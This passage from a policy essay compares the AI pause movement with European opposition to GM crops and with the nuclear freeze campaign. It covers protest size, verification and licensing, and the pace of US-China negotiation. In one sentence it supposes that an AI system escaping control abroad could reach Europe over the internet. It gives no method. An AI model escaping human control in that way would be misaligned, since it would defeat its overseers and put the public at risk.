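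Other historians give more weight to Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and to Reagan's own horror of nuclear weapons. The protests alone cannot explain the treaty, because the crowds had shrunk long before the two men signed it. But the case is evidence against Leicht's view that a movement with a crude demand is useless for precise policy. If Wittner is right, the protesters made negotiation more attractive to Reagan, and diplomats then worked out terms that were not on the protesters' signs.

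### Where the analogies fail

| | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear freeze | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protests | Mostly small | Up to a million people | Perhaps 1,000 people |
| Who could grant the demand | A national government or a supermarket | The United States and the Soviet Union together | The United States and China, at least |
| If nobody agreed | New crops stayed off the market | Both sides kept building weapons | Companies keep building models |
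| How others could check | Test the seeds and food | Count missiles by satellite and inspect sites | Track chips and inspect data centres |

Opponents of GM crops had a great advantage because each new crop needed approval, so they could win by preventing a decision. Residents can do the same when a data centre needs rezoning. AI companies mostly don't need permission to train a model, so deadlock helps them. Under a licensing law, deadlock would help protesters instead, so such a law would do more for them than let them block a single model.

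European governments could also keep GM crops out of their own fields without anyone else's consent. A country can restrict the use of AI in the same way, for example by banning it from schools or hiring. But if Europe banned the training of frontier models, most of that work would continue in the United States and China, and an AI system that escaped control there could still reach Europe over the internet. This is a serious problem for PauseAI, whose chapters, apart from the independent American group, are mostly in Europe and Australia.

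The nuclear freeze is the better guide to an international agreement, and it is discouraging. Leicht told ChinaTalk that a pause would hold back one of the few technologies in which America is clearly ahead, while China used the time to improve its chips. Reagan objected to the freeze on similar grounds. A fair treaty might therefore also have to cover Chinese chip-making, which would be extremely hard to verify. There is some interest in an agreement in China, since leading scientists there have repeatedly signed international warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

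Both cases suggest that public pressure may work too slowly for AI. Europe blocked new GM crops a little over three years after the mad cow announcement, and the missile treaty came seven years after Forsberg's proposal. Deterrence held during the negotiations, and the weapons did not help design their successors. In the three and a half years since PauseAI's first protest, AI has gone from GPT-4 to systems that write most of the code at leading AI companies. At the nuclear freeze campaign's pace, a treaty would come in 2030, seven years after that protest.
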